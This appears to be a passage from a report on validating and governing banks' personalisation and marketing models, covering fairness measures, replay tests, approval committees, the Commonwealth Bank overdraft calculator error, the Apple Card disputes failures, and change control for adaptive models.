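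An eligibility rule could instead bar high-cost credit offers to anyone who has been overdrawn for most of the past three months. The rule works immediately, but if staff write it too broadly, it may also hide a cheaper loan that would help the customer pay off expensive debts. Validators can check for this by counting how many customers each rule removes from each offer. The same count would reveal the lost hardship flags in the earlier example, because the rule in that example would remove nobody.

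Validators can review arbitration by replaying past customer contacts through the proposed system, complete with its models, rules and weights. They might take 1,000 customers whose salary stopped two months ago and who have no hardship flag. If the system would show 700 of them a card offer and only 40 a message about help with repayments, the validators have found a serious fault, even if every propensity model is sound. They can then double the business weight on the hardship message, rerun the test and count how many customers would see something different.

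A replay shows what customers would have seen but not how they would have reacted, so the bank needs a small pilot with real customers. Outcomes from the pilot can also help validators assess the business weights, since SR 26-2 recommends checking a model against real results where it relies heavily on expert judgement.

### Fairness between groups

*Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways marketing models can treat groups unfairly. In an allocation harm, the bank withholds something from a group, for example by making offers to one group less often than to another. In a quality-of-service harm, the model works less well for one group, which may get poorly matched recommendations.

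The usual measure of unequal allocation is the ratio of selection rates:

selection ratio = (share of group A that sees the offer) ÷ (share of group B that sees the offer)

A ratio of 1 means that the offer reaches both groups at the same rate. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) applies this measure to lending, calls it disparate impact, and says it should be close to 1 for a bank to count as fair. The paper also describes equal opportunity, which compares only the people in each group who would repay their loans.

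In the invented example below, a bank pilots a loan offer by showing it to 10,000 women and 10,000 men. After launch, it plans to show the offer only to customers with a score of 6%.

| Group | Score | Customers | Expected to accept | Accepted in the pilot | Would see the offer after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Women | 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 160 | No |
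| Men | 6% | 4,000 | 240 | 240 | Yes |
| Men | 2% | 6,000 | 120 | 120 | No |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both women and men, but the offer would reach 20% of women and 40% of men, a selection ratio of 0.5. The gap remains if validators look only at people who want the loan. Of those who accepted it in the pilot, 120 of 280 women (43%) and 240 of 360 men (67%) would see it after launch.

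Whether this is a problem depends mainly on the product. If the loan replaces expensive card debt and saves the average borrower $300 a year, the bank would fail to offer that saving to 160 women and 120 men who want it. If the loan is expensive and many borrowers will struggle to repay it, men are treated worse because the bank is promoting it to twice as many men as women.

Validators should also ask why the scores differ. More of the women may already have a cheaper loan, in which case the gap is fairly harmless. Or fewer women may have thought of borrowing from the bank because it advertised its loans for years with pictures of men and sports cars. The model would be calibrated in both cases, so the validator cannot tell from its scores which explanation is right.

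Making the rates equal can also do harm. The bank could show the loan to another 2,000 women, chosen at random from those with a score of 2%. The selection ratio would rise to 1 and about 40 more women would take the loan. If it is a bad loan, those women would be worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a theoretical study of lending, models this effect. In its model, a default costs the bank money and lowers the borrower's credit score.

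The law may rule out this remedy anyway, because the bank would be choosing customers by sex. Kim and colleagues explain that the law prohibits direct discrimination, so lenders cannot use certain characteristics as inputs to a model. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage, can be lawful if the means are appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. In the example, the bank could avoid the problem by showing the offer to everyone. It would reach all 280 women and 360 men who want the loan, but would have to show 14,000 more offers to gain 280 more acceptances.

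Leaving sex out of the inputs does not remove the gap, because other data can act as a proxy for sex. From the same transactions, Kim and colleagues' models predicted whether an applicant was female, had a child or had a disability, with AUCs from 0.796 to 0.917. When the researchers simulated a lender that accepted the 20% of applicants least likely to have a returned direct debit, acceptance rates differed substantially between protected groups. The researchers call for guidance on how large a disparity is acceptable, and on how banks can monitor disparities without data on the protected characteristics. A validator needs that data to calculate the selection ratio.

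### The Veritas marketing case

Singapore's Veritas project applied measures like these to bank marketing. In 2018, MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI in finance. It then brought together more than 25 banks, insurers and technology firms to work out how to apply them. The first phase examined fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing, and HSBC led the marketing case (HSBC, 2021).

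*Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021) sets out the group's five-part method. The bank describes the system's objectives and context, examines the data and models for unintended bias, measures disadvantage, justifies any use of personal attributes and examines how it will monitor the system. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) explains that the people responsible for the system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges their answers. McCalman's employer, the research body Gradient Institute, worked on the marketing case with HSBC and a unit of the insurer IAG.

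The case concerned marketing for an unsecured personal loan. The team used synthetic data (records of invented customers) because a full assessment would have exposed confidential details of the bank's customers and strategy. They reasoned that if marketing causes someone to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system is partly responsible for what follows. So one thing they measured was how much marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk in" customers, who come to the bank unprompted. They calculated this overall and for groups at particular risk.

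An invented example shows why this measure is useful. A bank calls 10,000 customers about a loan and does not call a similar group of 10,000. In the group it calls, 300 customers take a loan and 24 of them default, a rate of 8%. In the other group, 200 take a loan and 10 default, a rate of 5%. The calls therefore produce 100 extra loans and 14 extra defaults, which means about 14% of the extra loans default, compared with 8% of all loans in the called group.

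The calculation needs the second group because the same person cannot be both contacted and left alone, as *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) points out. Nobody can therefore know which particular borrowers the calls persuaded. A bank that calls every promising customer has no comparison group and cannot make the calculation.

The main published findings concern foreign nationals. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021) reports that the bank had historically approved a smaller share of their loan applications, and that the team saw a risk that a system trained on this history would disadvantage them further. The team considered adjusting the selection threshold for foreign nationals to reduce the bias. It also found that their rejection rate would be higher if the system ignored nationality,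 and judged that using this attribute was justified. This finding contradicts the common intuition that a system is fairer if it cannot see personal characteristics. Banks in other jurisdictions would have to check whether their law allows the same choice.

All the customers were simulated, so the findings are only weak evidence of how HSBC's actual marketing treated foreign nationals. McCalman reports that the banks in the team also assessed similar real systems internally, but outsiders cannot compare the two sets of results. Other banks can still reuse the procedure. The project also produced free software, described on PyPI's *veritastool* page. The software calculates fairness measures, shows how much performance a bank gives up to improve them, and includes a tutorial on a model that picks existing customers for a marketing call about a loan.

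A weakness of the method is that the system's owners choose their own fairness objectives and measures, so they could pick ones that the system is sure to pass. McCalman defends this by arguing that no single definition of fairness suits every system, and suggests letting affected people, ethics panels and regulators see parts of the assessment. A validator can also insist that the owners choose their measures before seeing any results.

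### The Commonwealth Bank overdraft error

Even a sound design can fail if the software does not implement it correctly. Commonwealth Bank used an automated calculator to check whether people applying for certain personal overdrafts could afford them. According to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission's release *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), a programming error between July 2011 and September 2015 caused the calculator to enter some applicants' declared housing costs as $0 and replace their declared living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower.

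The bank approved 9,577 people whom it would otherwise have declined, and gave another 1,152 people higher limits than it should have. Some of them had declared expenses greater than their income. The bank found the error in an internal review and reported it to ASIC, following surveillance by the regulator. It paid four infringement notices totalling A$180,000, or about A$17 for each of these customers, and told ASIC it would write off about A$2.5 million in overdraft balances. Paying the notices was not an admission of guilt.

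An implementation test would have caught the error. The tester enters made-up applicants into the finished software and compares its answer for each with the right answer, calculated by hand. The monthly figures below are invented, with a benchmark of $1,200 for living expenses.

| Test applicant | Income | Declared housing | Declared living expenses | Correct surplus | Surplus with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
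| Lives rent-free, spends little | $4,000 | $0 | $1,200 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Pays rent, spends more | $4,000 | $1,500 | $1,800 | $700 | $2,800 |
| Spends more than they earn | $3,000 | $1,600 | $1,700 | −$300 | $1,800 |

The choice of applicants matters, since the first one would not have revealed the error. Testers also have to cover every route by which an application can reach the calculator, because the error affected only some routes. A random sample of real applications would have been less reliable. If an error affects 2% of applications, more than half of random samples of 30 will contain no affected case.

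The earlier validation steps could easily have missed the fault because it lay between the application form and the affordability formula. The formula itself was presumably sound, and would have given the right answers if a validator had tested it on a separate file with the correct expenses.

ASIC does not say whether the error was present when the calculator went live or was introduced by a later edit. If it came later, catching it would have required repeating the test after the edit. ASIC's deputy chairman, Peter Kell, drew the lesson that automated systems need continuous monitoring, particularly of whether information enters them correctly. Commonwealth Bank (2016) described the people affected as a small number of its overdraft applicants, but the error lasted for more than four years, and a test with two or three well-chosen applicants could have revealed it in an afternoon.

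### Systems bought from suppliers

Validators have less information about a system when the bank buys it. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand a supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance, although the agencies accept that the supplier may keep the code, data or method secret. Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) reports on an Australian government pilot in which the bank took part. Businesses that bought AI recognised that they remained accountable for it, but they depended on their suppliers to explain how a model made decisions, what data it had learned from and where it would not work well.

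Much of the testing is still possible when a supplier keeps the workings of its model secret. Validators can run the model on the bank's past customers and compare its scores with what those customers did. They can change one input at a time, such as the number of days overdrawn, and see how the score changes. They can also build a simple model of their own and investigate the customers whose scores differ most between the two. In a next-best-action system like Pega's, the bank's own staff set the eligibility rules and business weights, so validators should examine those even if the supplier's model is secret.

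Other checks require the training data. If the supplier trained its model on records that included the bank's own customers, a test on those customers will make the model look better than it is, and the bank may have no way of knowing. Validators also cannot tell whether the supplier had enough data on groups such as recent migrants. They can test the model on the recent migrants among the bank's customers, but if there are only 200 and 2% respond to an offer, the result will depend on about four people.

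Banks may also hesitate to use real customer records in these tests. ICO's *Synthetic data to test the effectiveness of a vulnerable persons detection system*, an illustrative case from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a bank that wants to buy software to spot vulnerable customers from their income and spending. The bank tests it on synthetic customers, because using real transactions would create security risks and involve more personal data than the test needs. Synthetic customers are good for finding crashes and crude errors, but they are weaker evidence that the software can recognise real hardship, because someone had to decide what hardship looks like in the data. If the designers gave every struggling customer a string of missed payments, software that looks for missed payments will do well, and the test will not reveal that it overlooks people who skip meals to pay every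 bill.

When a supplier refuses to answer important questions, the bank can decline to buy the system or restrict its use. The risk of an unexplained model is tolerable if the model ranks travel articles in the bank's app, but much harder to accept if it sets credit limits.

### Written limits on use

The validator ends the report by listing the conditions under which the model is reliable. The inventory entry for the card-offer model already prohibits using it for credit decisions. The validator might also limit the model to adults with at least six months of account history and require a new review if the bank wants to use it in branches. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if misused.

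Limits also matter when a bank cannot wait for full validation. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model early, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A flood might justify the early launch of a model that finds customers who need emergency help, but wanting card offers ready for Christmas is a much weaker reason.

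A limit on a model's use is easy to break if it is written only in a report, because a marketing manager who reuses the scores two years later may never have read the report. Where possible, developers should build the limit into the software. An eligibility rule can exclude customers with less than six months of history, and access controls can stop the credit team's systems from reading the scores. The validator can then test both before launch, like any other rule.

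## Committees, sign-off and named responsibility

A validator can list a system's faults and propose limits on its use, but someone else usually decides whether the bank launches it. Whoever decides signs the decision by name and accepts the risk that remains after testing. Large banks tend to send systems in the top materiality tiers to a committee and leave the rest to a single authorised manager.

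### From validation report to decision

The American agencies leave the procedure to each bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) does not mention committees or boards of directors, although the 2011 guidance had a section on the duties of the board and senior management. The agencies now describe clear roles, well-defined accountability and a named person for each key activity as sound practice.

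A typical procedure for the card-offer model might run as follows. The model's owner in card marketing submits it for approval. A secretary from the model risk team checks that the papers are complete and sends them to the members a week before the meeting. The papers include the validation report, the inventory entry, the developers' reply to each finding, a monitoring plan and instructions for switching the model off. The chair comes from the risk function, and the members from cards, data science, compliance, privacy and the hardship team. The validator presents the findings, and the owner answers questions but does not vote.

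The papers need to describe what will happen to customers, because few committee members can work that out from an AUC of 0.81. They can include results from the replay test described earlier that any member can judge, such as "of 1,000 customers whose salary stopped two months ago, 700 would see a card offer and 40 would see a message about help with repayments".

The committee then has four main choices.

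| Decision | What it could mean for the card-offer model |
|---|---|
| Approve | The model goes live for all app users |
| Approve with conditions | The model goes live, and the developers must correct its scores for customers under 25 within 60 days |
| Limit | The model goes live only for customers who have not been overdrawn in the past three months |
| Reject | The bank keeps the old model, and the owner may submit a new version later |

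A committee that is worried about harm should impose a limit rather than a condition, and lift the limit once the developers have made the fix. A limit protects customers from the first day, but a condition is a promise to fix something later, and customers live with the fault until the owner keeps that promise.

Committee members often disagree, and the minutes should record who objected and why. If the compliance member opposed the launch because of the 700 card offers, minutes that recorded only "the committee approved the model" would leave out an objection that could help the monitoring team decide what to watch.

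An exception is permission to depart from the bank's own policy. For example, if the policy requires a new validation every two years, the owner of an older model might ask for six more months. The record should state which rule the bank is setting aside, why, who approved the exception, any extra controls and when the exception ends. The agencies say that one purpose of good documentation is to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Three open exceptions are probably harmless, but a bank with 300 is no longer following its policy in practice.

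Banks differ most on who can stop a launch. At one bank, the head of model risk can refuse approval, and the head of cards can appeal to the chief risk officer, but the model stays off during the appeal. At another, a committee advises and the head of cards decides. That committee lacks what the agencies call the standing to effect change, even if its discussions and minutes are the same as those at the first bank.

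A committee with formal authority to refuse a model also needs release software that enforces its decisions. The software should check for an approval number from the inventory and block any model that lacks one. Otherwise, an engineer could release a model the committee had refused.

### Launching before validation is finished

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow banks to launch a model before validation is finished when the need is urgent, with extra controls and a warning to the people concerned. They also consider it sound practice to pay closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it.

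SR 26-2 sets no maximum period for early use, so a committee should set one. In the earlier example of a model that finds customers who need emergency help after a flood, the committee could approve the model for 30 days, only in named postcodes and only for messages about help, not credit offers. It could tell call-centre staff that the model misses customers who have recently moved, and ask a specialist to check 50 of the model's selections each day. If the validator had not reported by day 30, the software would switch the model off unless the committee met and extended the approval.

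The automatic stop matters because finishing the validation becomes less urgent once the model is running. Before launch, the owner wants it finished and will chase the developers for documents. Afterwards, the owner already has the model in use, and the validator has other models to review.

### Commonwealth Bank's committees

CommBank (2026) announced its report *Our Approach to Adopting AI* in February 2026. The report is unusually open about who oversees what. The bank treats AI as a material risk type, so the board sets the bank's appetite for AI risk every year. iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* compares this to how the board sets limits on its appetite for lending and liquidity risk.

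A risk appetite is the amount of risk the board is willing to accept. It helps the people who approve models only if they can tell when a proposal exceeds it. A statement such as "We have a low appetite for unfair outcomes" would rarely settle whether a proposal does, but a limit such as "No more than 50 customers with a hardship flag may see a credit offer in any month" sometimes would. The bank has not published the wording of its own appetite for AI risk.

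The roles below come from Commonwealth Bank's report.

| Body or person | Role |
|---|---|
| Board | Sets risk appetite; holds the chief executive and executive team accountable for AI risks |
| Model Risk Governance Committee | Oversees the model risk framework; supports the approval of models, including AI models |
| AI Risk Committee | Oversees the AI risk framework; challenges and advises on higher-risk uses of AI |
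| Business-unit risk committees | Help manage risk in their units; may review and evaluate AI models |
| Authorised individual | Approves each model before deployment |

The Model Risk Governance Committee gets its authority from the executive team's financial risk committee, so disagreements about a model can be escalated. Committees can also take some matters directly to the board.

Only the authorised individuals in the last row of the table have the plain power to approve. The committees support, oversee, challenge and advise, and technical committees join in the approval if a model's risk rating requires it. Putting one person's name on the approval makes it harder for that person to blame the group. But the report does not specify what happens if the AI Risk Committee advises against a launch and the authorised individual wants to proceed, or where in the bank these individuals work.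 Their position matters because an approver in card marketing would have very different reasons to say yes from an approver in the risk function.

The bank's teams first pre-screen each proposed AI system, long before final approval. If a system needs enhanced oversight, subject experts and senior leaders review it before anyone starts building it. This is a sensible time to refuse a bad idea, because everyone involved has more to lose from a refusal six months later, when the developers have spent the budget and the marketing team has planned the campaign.

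The Customer Engagement Engine is older than most of this structure. It was already making tens of millions of decisions a day when the bank released a model risk framework covering AI in 2021 or 2022, and the bank set up a dedicated AI governance forum in 2024. The bank presumably had other controls at the time, but its newer committees inherited a system they had not approved. Such a committee has to decide whether to review the old models properly or treat years of use as evidence that they are sound. The overdraft calculator ran with an error for more than four years, which is a good reason to prefer a proper review.

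The published structure also does not show how often approvers reject, limit or send back models. A bank could fairly easily publish the number of such models each year.

### DBS and the MindForge handbook

DBS, the largest bank in Singapore, describes its arrangements in case studies from Project MindForge, an industry project led by MAS. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms wrote the project's AI Risk Management Toolkit (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). The toolkit contains a handbook for executives, a handbook for the staff who carry out the work, and case studies from DBS, the Swiss private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

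The toolkit is voluntary guidance from the industry. According to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, the consortium intended the executive handbook for firms at any stage of adopting AI. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* notes that the longer handbook follows the structure of MAS's proposed guidelines. MAS issued the final guidelines in October, so a bank that copied its procedures from the handbook in March should compare them with the final text.

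According to Yeo's summary of the case study, DBS governs approval through a framework called Responsible Data Use. Staff evaluate each proposed use of AI against legal and security requirements, ethical considerations and controls over deployment. They also assess its materiality, which determines the oversight it receives. Accountability extends to senior management and the board, and a central repository tracks every AI model throughout its life.

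This resembles Commonwealth Bank's structure, but DBS centres its assessment on the use case, meaning a particular job that the bank wants AI to do. Celent (2025), a research firm that gave DBS an award for model risk management, counts over 370 use cases and over 800 models. IMAS's *Project MindForge Phase 2 Q2 Virtual Webinar* (2025), an event notice from Singapore's investment management association, gives the same number of use cases but more than 1,500 models. Depending on which count is right, a use case at DBS contains between two and four models on average. A committee that approves use cases therefore has fewer items to consider than one that approves individual models, and is more likely to see how the models, rules and weights work together. It may also look less closely at each model, so the bank still needs someone to check the models individually.

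Commonwealth Bank's AI Risk Committee advises on use cases too, which suggests that the two banks are closer in practice than their descriptions imply.

Celent also reports that DBS cut the average time for its generative AI projects to produce value from 18 months to two or three months. This covers the whole project, so it is weak evidence about approval. Better procedures, simpler projects or lighter review could each explain part of the gain. The case study gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant for the bank's programmers, which DBS released in phases with human oversight and strict data controls. A phased release gives approvers several chances to stop a project, but a coding assistant for employees is a much easier case than software that chooses credit offers for customers.

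### What executives answer for

Committees can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. Britain and Australia both try to prevent this by attaching duties to individual executives.

In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. To sanction a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a requirement, that this happened in the manager's area, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. In SS1/23, the PRA also expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall model risk framework.

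In practice, executives defend themselves with records. If the card-offer model caused trouble, the head of cards would want to show the validator's findings, their own questions about those findings, the answers, and the reasons for going ahead. Delegating the decision is a reasonable defence if the delegate was competent and the head of cards checked the work from time to time, but a poor one if the delegate approved 200 models in a year and nobody looked at them.

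Australia's Financial Accountability Regime replaced an earlier law for banks in March 2024. It requires accountable persons, who are mainly directors and senior executives, to act with honesty, integrity, due skill, care and diligence. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would damage the bank's soundness or lead to a material breach of certain financial laws. The Act's examples of reasonable steps include proper controls and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. A bank must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, unless the amount is small. It must reduce that pay if the person fails in these duties, and the regulators can also disqualify the person.

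Like SR 26-2, these rules fit credit decisions better than personalised offers, because both regimes depend heavily on whether the bank has broken a law or endangered itself. Britain narrowed this gap in July 2023, when the FCA's Consumer Duty began requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank can foresee harm fairly easily if a replay test shows 700 card offers going to people who have lost their income.

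There appears to be no published case in either country of an executive sanctioned over a model that makes customer decisions. The nearest British case concerns an IT migration. In April 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main IT supplier adequately. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without getting enough evidence that this was true.

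The same reasoning would probably apply to an executive who accepted a supplier's word that its propensity model was fair. But the TSB failure was public within hours, and nobody had to prove that it had harmed customers. A skewed ranking of offers causes no outage, so a regulator would have to find the harm before it could ask who was responsible. The Commonwealth Bank overdraft error is not a precedent, because it ended in 2015, before Australia had a regime of this kind.

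Personal liability can also make executives too cautious. The head of cards may ask for more signatures and longer papers, which are good evidence of reasonable steps but may not benefit customers. Liability may also delay a hardship model more than a sales model, because the sales model brings in revenue to justify the risk.

### Too many models for one committee

A committee that meets monthly and takes ten items at each meeting handles 120 a year. If it had to approve 450 models, the smaller of the two 2023 counts for Commonwealth Bank's engine, it would need 3.75 years to consider each one once. With 1,000 models, it would need more than eight years. If each meeting lasts two hours, each item gets 12 minutes on average.

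Banks usually delegate approval by tier. Suppose the bank puts 20 of the 450 models in the top tier, 80 in the middle and 350 at the bottom. The committee approves the top tier, the head of model risk approves the middle tier, and authorised managers in the business approve the bottom tier. The committee then has 100 slots left for changes, renewals and exceptions, and can spend an hour on a difficult model.

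Delegation solves the problem of volume, and no large bank could manage without it, but it means that a model's tier determines who reviews it. A card-offer model in the bottom tier never reaches the committee members who would have asked about customers short of money. The managers who approve bottom-tier models also work close to the people who want to launch them. Each may make a defensible decision about their own model without noticing that 40 other managers have approved similar ones for the same customers.

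The committee can recover some of this by checking a sample of delegated approvals. If 20 of the 350 were mistakes and the committee re-examines 35 chosen at random, it will find two of the mistakes on average, with about an 11% chance of finding none. A sample chosen for risk would do better, such as one made up of every model that affects credit offers and any that a manager approved within a day of receiving the papers.

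It could also review the whole next-best-action system once a year, in addition to its parts. One agenda item would be enough to discuss which customers see mostly credit offers, which see mostly help, and whether the board would be comfortable with that split.

### How approval goes wrong

Delegation does not help with the top-tier systems that still go to the committee, where ten members may each assume that someone else has read the technical appendix. The compliance member might rely on the validator, the validator might assume that the head of cards has considered the customers, and the head of cards might take the committee's approval as proof that everything is fine. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies for their AI use cases. There are good reasons to involve several people, but one of them has to be responsible for the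 decision and unable to shift that responsibility to the others.

Many committee members also cannot judge what they are reading. Training helps, and so does adding a member from outside the bank. A cheaper remedy is to assign each member one question and record the answer in the minutes. The hardship team's representative, for example, would have to state whether the model is acceptable for customers in financial difficulty, rather than stay quiet while others discussed calibration.

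Conditions are the easiest part of an approval to neglect. Suppose a committee approves 60 systems a year with two conditions each. If owners close 80% of the 120 conditions and forget the rest, 24 more are left open each year, making 120 after five years. The bank has already found and recorded the faults behind these conditions and judged them important enough to fix. As with early use, each condition should have an owner and a deadline, and the software should restrict the model if the condition is still open after the deadline.

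ASIC, the Australian regulator, found in 2024 that some firms lacked even the policies that a committee would apply. Its report REP 798, *Beware the gap*, covered 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, which reported 624 uses of AI in operation or development in December 2023. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about the use of AI. ASIC warned that governance was falling behind firms' adoption of AI.

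An approver at such a firm who objected to the 700 card offers would have had no written rule to cite, only a personal opinion against a sales forecast. The data are almost three years old and so a poor guide to current practice, particularly for generative AI. The 2026 British survey found that human approval before deployment was widespread. But a firm can have someone approve a system without having a policy on fairness, so this does not show that firms have closed the gap ASIC described.

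### The Apple Card launch

Apple Card, an American credit card, shows that a launch can go wrong after approval even when regulators find no unlawful bias in the credit decisions. Apple designed the app and the advertising, and Goldman Sachs Bank USA made the lending decisions and handled customers' transaction disputes. Two public agencies later investigated the launch and made findings about different parts of it.

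The first inquiry began with a complaint on Twitter in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur wrote that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between himself and his wife. Customer service could not explain the entrepreneur's case, and the bank's policy required customers to wait six months for a higher limit.

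For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through neutral policies with unequal effects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

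The finding is limited because comparing people with equivalent credit histories does not show whether those histories reflect earlier unfairness, and the department stressed that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem. But the bank did well on the question that a model approval committee would normally ask. It had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model and to check for unequal effects, and it could give the department the reasons for each decision that drew a complaint.

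The bank was much less prepared for customers' reactions. The New York State Department of Financial Services concluded that, in its rush to launch, the bank seemed unprepared for the possibility that a complex model's instant answers would surprise people. Internal deadlines and pressure to meet a launch date made this worse. Within days of the complaints, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. The bank was able to do this in November, so a committee could have asked for it before the August launch.

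The second inquiry, by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), examined how Goldman handled disputes and found more serious failures. Its *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank sets out the findings, which Goldman neither admitted nor denied.

Under their December 2017 agreement, Goldman and Apple aimed to launch their card on 1 March 2019. Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes this clause as an incentive for an earlier launch. Presentations to Goldman's boards before the launch listed "tight timelines", the bank's first large-scale use of an outside customer contact centre, and the chance that customer numbers would grow faster than in past card launches.

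On 16 August 2019, four days before the card went on sale, the bank's board received a presentation on a third-party readiness assessment. It advised that there were "no significant impediments to launch", but also reported that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological problems.

Once customers began to dispute transactions, the bank made widespread mistakes, which came from its systems and procedures as well as its staff. American rules require a card issuer to acknowledge a written notice of a billing error within 30 days, and to resolve it within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Between the launch and at least December 2021, the bank sent late, or failed to send, about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 letters giving the outcome. Some customers could not tell whether they had to pay the disputed amount to avoid interest. The bank also reported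 hundreds of customers to credit reporting agencies over amounts still in dispute. In December 2019, four months into these problems, the two companies added an instalment plan to the card.

According to the CFPB, Apple and Goldman had to pay more than $89 million in total. Apple's penalty was $25 million, so Goldman had to pay over $64 million. The CFPB ended its order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple paid.

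How much the board knew is debatable. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a summary of the case, calls the August presentation a warning. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, Chopra went further, telling reporters that the board had heard about the problems and gone ahead because of Apple's penalty clause. The order records both the clause and the presentation but, in its account of the launch, does not give the clause as the reason for the board's response to the presentation. A director could have read "no significant impediments" as the conclusion and the disputes system as a detail that staff would sort out.

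That reading would have been easier to avoid if the paper had set out a decision for the board to make. A director could not tell from "not fully ready" how many disputes the system could handle, what would happen to the rest, or when the repairs would be finished. Someone needed to ask for those details, and the chair needed to postpone the vote until they arrived.

Model validation would probably not have caught the problem. The disputes system did not decide who got a card, so a committee responsible only for the lending model could have approved that model in good conscience. The division of work between the companies also made it harder to see the whole process, because customers reported problems through an app that Apple had designed and Goldman had to investigate those reports.

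The board could not have known about the $64 million, which makes the $25 million for a delay look small in hindsight. A delay might also have cost much more than one payment. The failures lasted at least 27 months after the launch. If the bank had needed that long to repair the system, and Apple had claimed $25 million for every 90 days, the bank would have owed $225 million.

Instead of postponing the whole launch, the board could also have asked Apple to agree to a limited one, with perhaps 20,000 cards until the disputes system passed a test. If 2% of those customers disputed a transaction each month, the bank would have had 400 cases a month, few enough for trained staff to handle by hand while the engineers finished their work.

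## Controlling changes after approval

A committee approves the version of a system that its members read about. This works well for a model that stays the same for a year, because the validation report still describes the model in use. A next-best-action system can differ from its approved version within a day, because its adaptive models may learn from new customer responses, a marketing team may add a message, or a manager may adjust a business weight.

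NAB's *Building smarter ways to connect with customers* (2026) reports that the bank has 3,500 adaptive models, compared with 800 in iTnews' *NAB says 800 adaptive models drive its 'customer brain'* (2024). If each model updated itself once a day, NAB would have about 1.3 million new model versions a year, while the monthly committee in the earlier example could consider 120 items.

### From 30 models to 250 in a week

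Commonwealth Bank's Customer Engagement Engine began with models that a committee could have reviewed one by one. Andrew McMullan, then the bank's general manager for customer decisioning, described its early years in a Pega conference talk reported by iTnews. The bank's data scientists built a model by hand for each of the first 30 or so conversations. When the bank moved into digital channels, it wanted about 250 conversations, and nearly every one needed its own model in each channel. The team used Pega's adaptive models and built 250 in one week. McMullan's data scientists told him that the old method would have taken almost three years.

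Launches also became faster. A new conversation originally took about eight weeks to reach customers. One 14 February, the team received a business problem in the morning and launched a conversation within five hours. McMullan wanted the bank to be able to launch the same day, "but not all the time".

These are the bank's own figures, presented at a supplier's event, and they cover building models, not reviewing them. If a light review takes half a week, as in the earlier example, reviewing 250 models would take one person about 2.7 working years, nearly as long as the hand-building the bank avoided. A reviewer can save most of that time by checking the shared template and settings once, but a fault in the template would then affect all 250 models.

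### Five kinds of change

Banks divide the work differently, but a typical arrangement might look like this.

| Change | Who can make it | Record it leaves | Return to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff retrain a model | Data scientists | New version in the inventory, with test results | Yes, in proportion to the change |
| An adaptive model updates itself | The software, within settings that data scientists choose | Automatic log, and saved copies if the bank keeps them | Only if the model crosses a limit |
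| New offer or message | Product or marketing staff | Entry in the catalogue of actions | Check of wording and audience, rarely of the whole ranking |
| Altered business weight or eligibility rule | Personalisation staff or business managers | Log of old and new values | Often none, unless the bank sets a limit |
| Vendor's software update | The supplier, sometimes on a date the bank chooses | Release notes and a new version number | Yes, ideally before use |

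Retraining by staff is the easiest change to control because someone has to release the new version. If data scientists retrain the card-offer model on newer records with the same inputs, a reviewer can compare the new scores with the old ones in a day or two. If they add the number of days overdrawn as an input, the reviewer has to check again which customers will see the offer. Under SS1/23, the PRA expects banks to match the depth of review to the materiality of the change, and to define in their policy what counts as material.

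*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It lists changes to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting operational components among the events that should prompt a review. OSFI explained in its replies to the industry that banks should also get approval before they implement a model change. The guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies has no comparable list. It notes only that the timing and nature of validation depend on factors such as the frequency and scope of changes.

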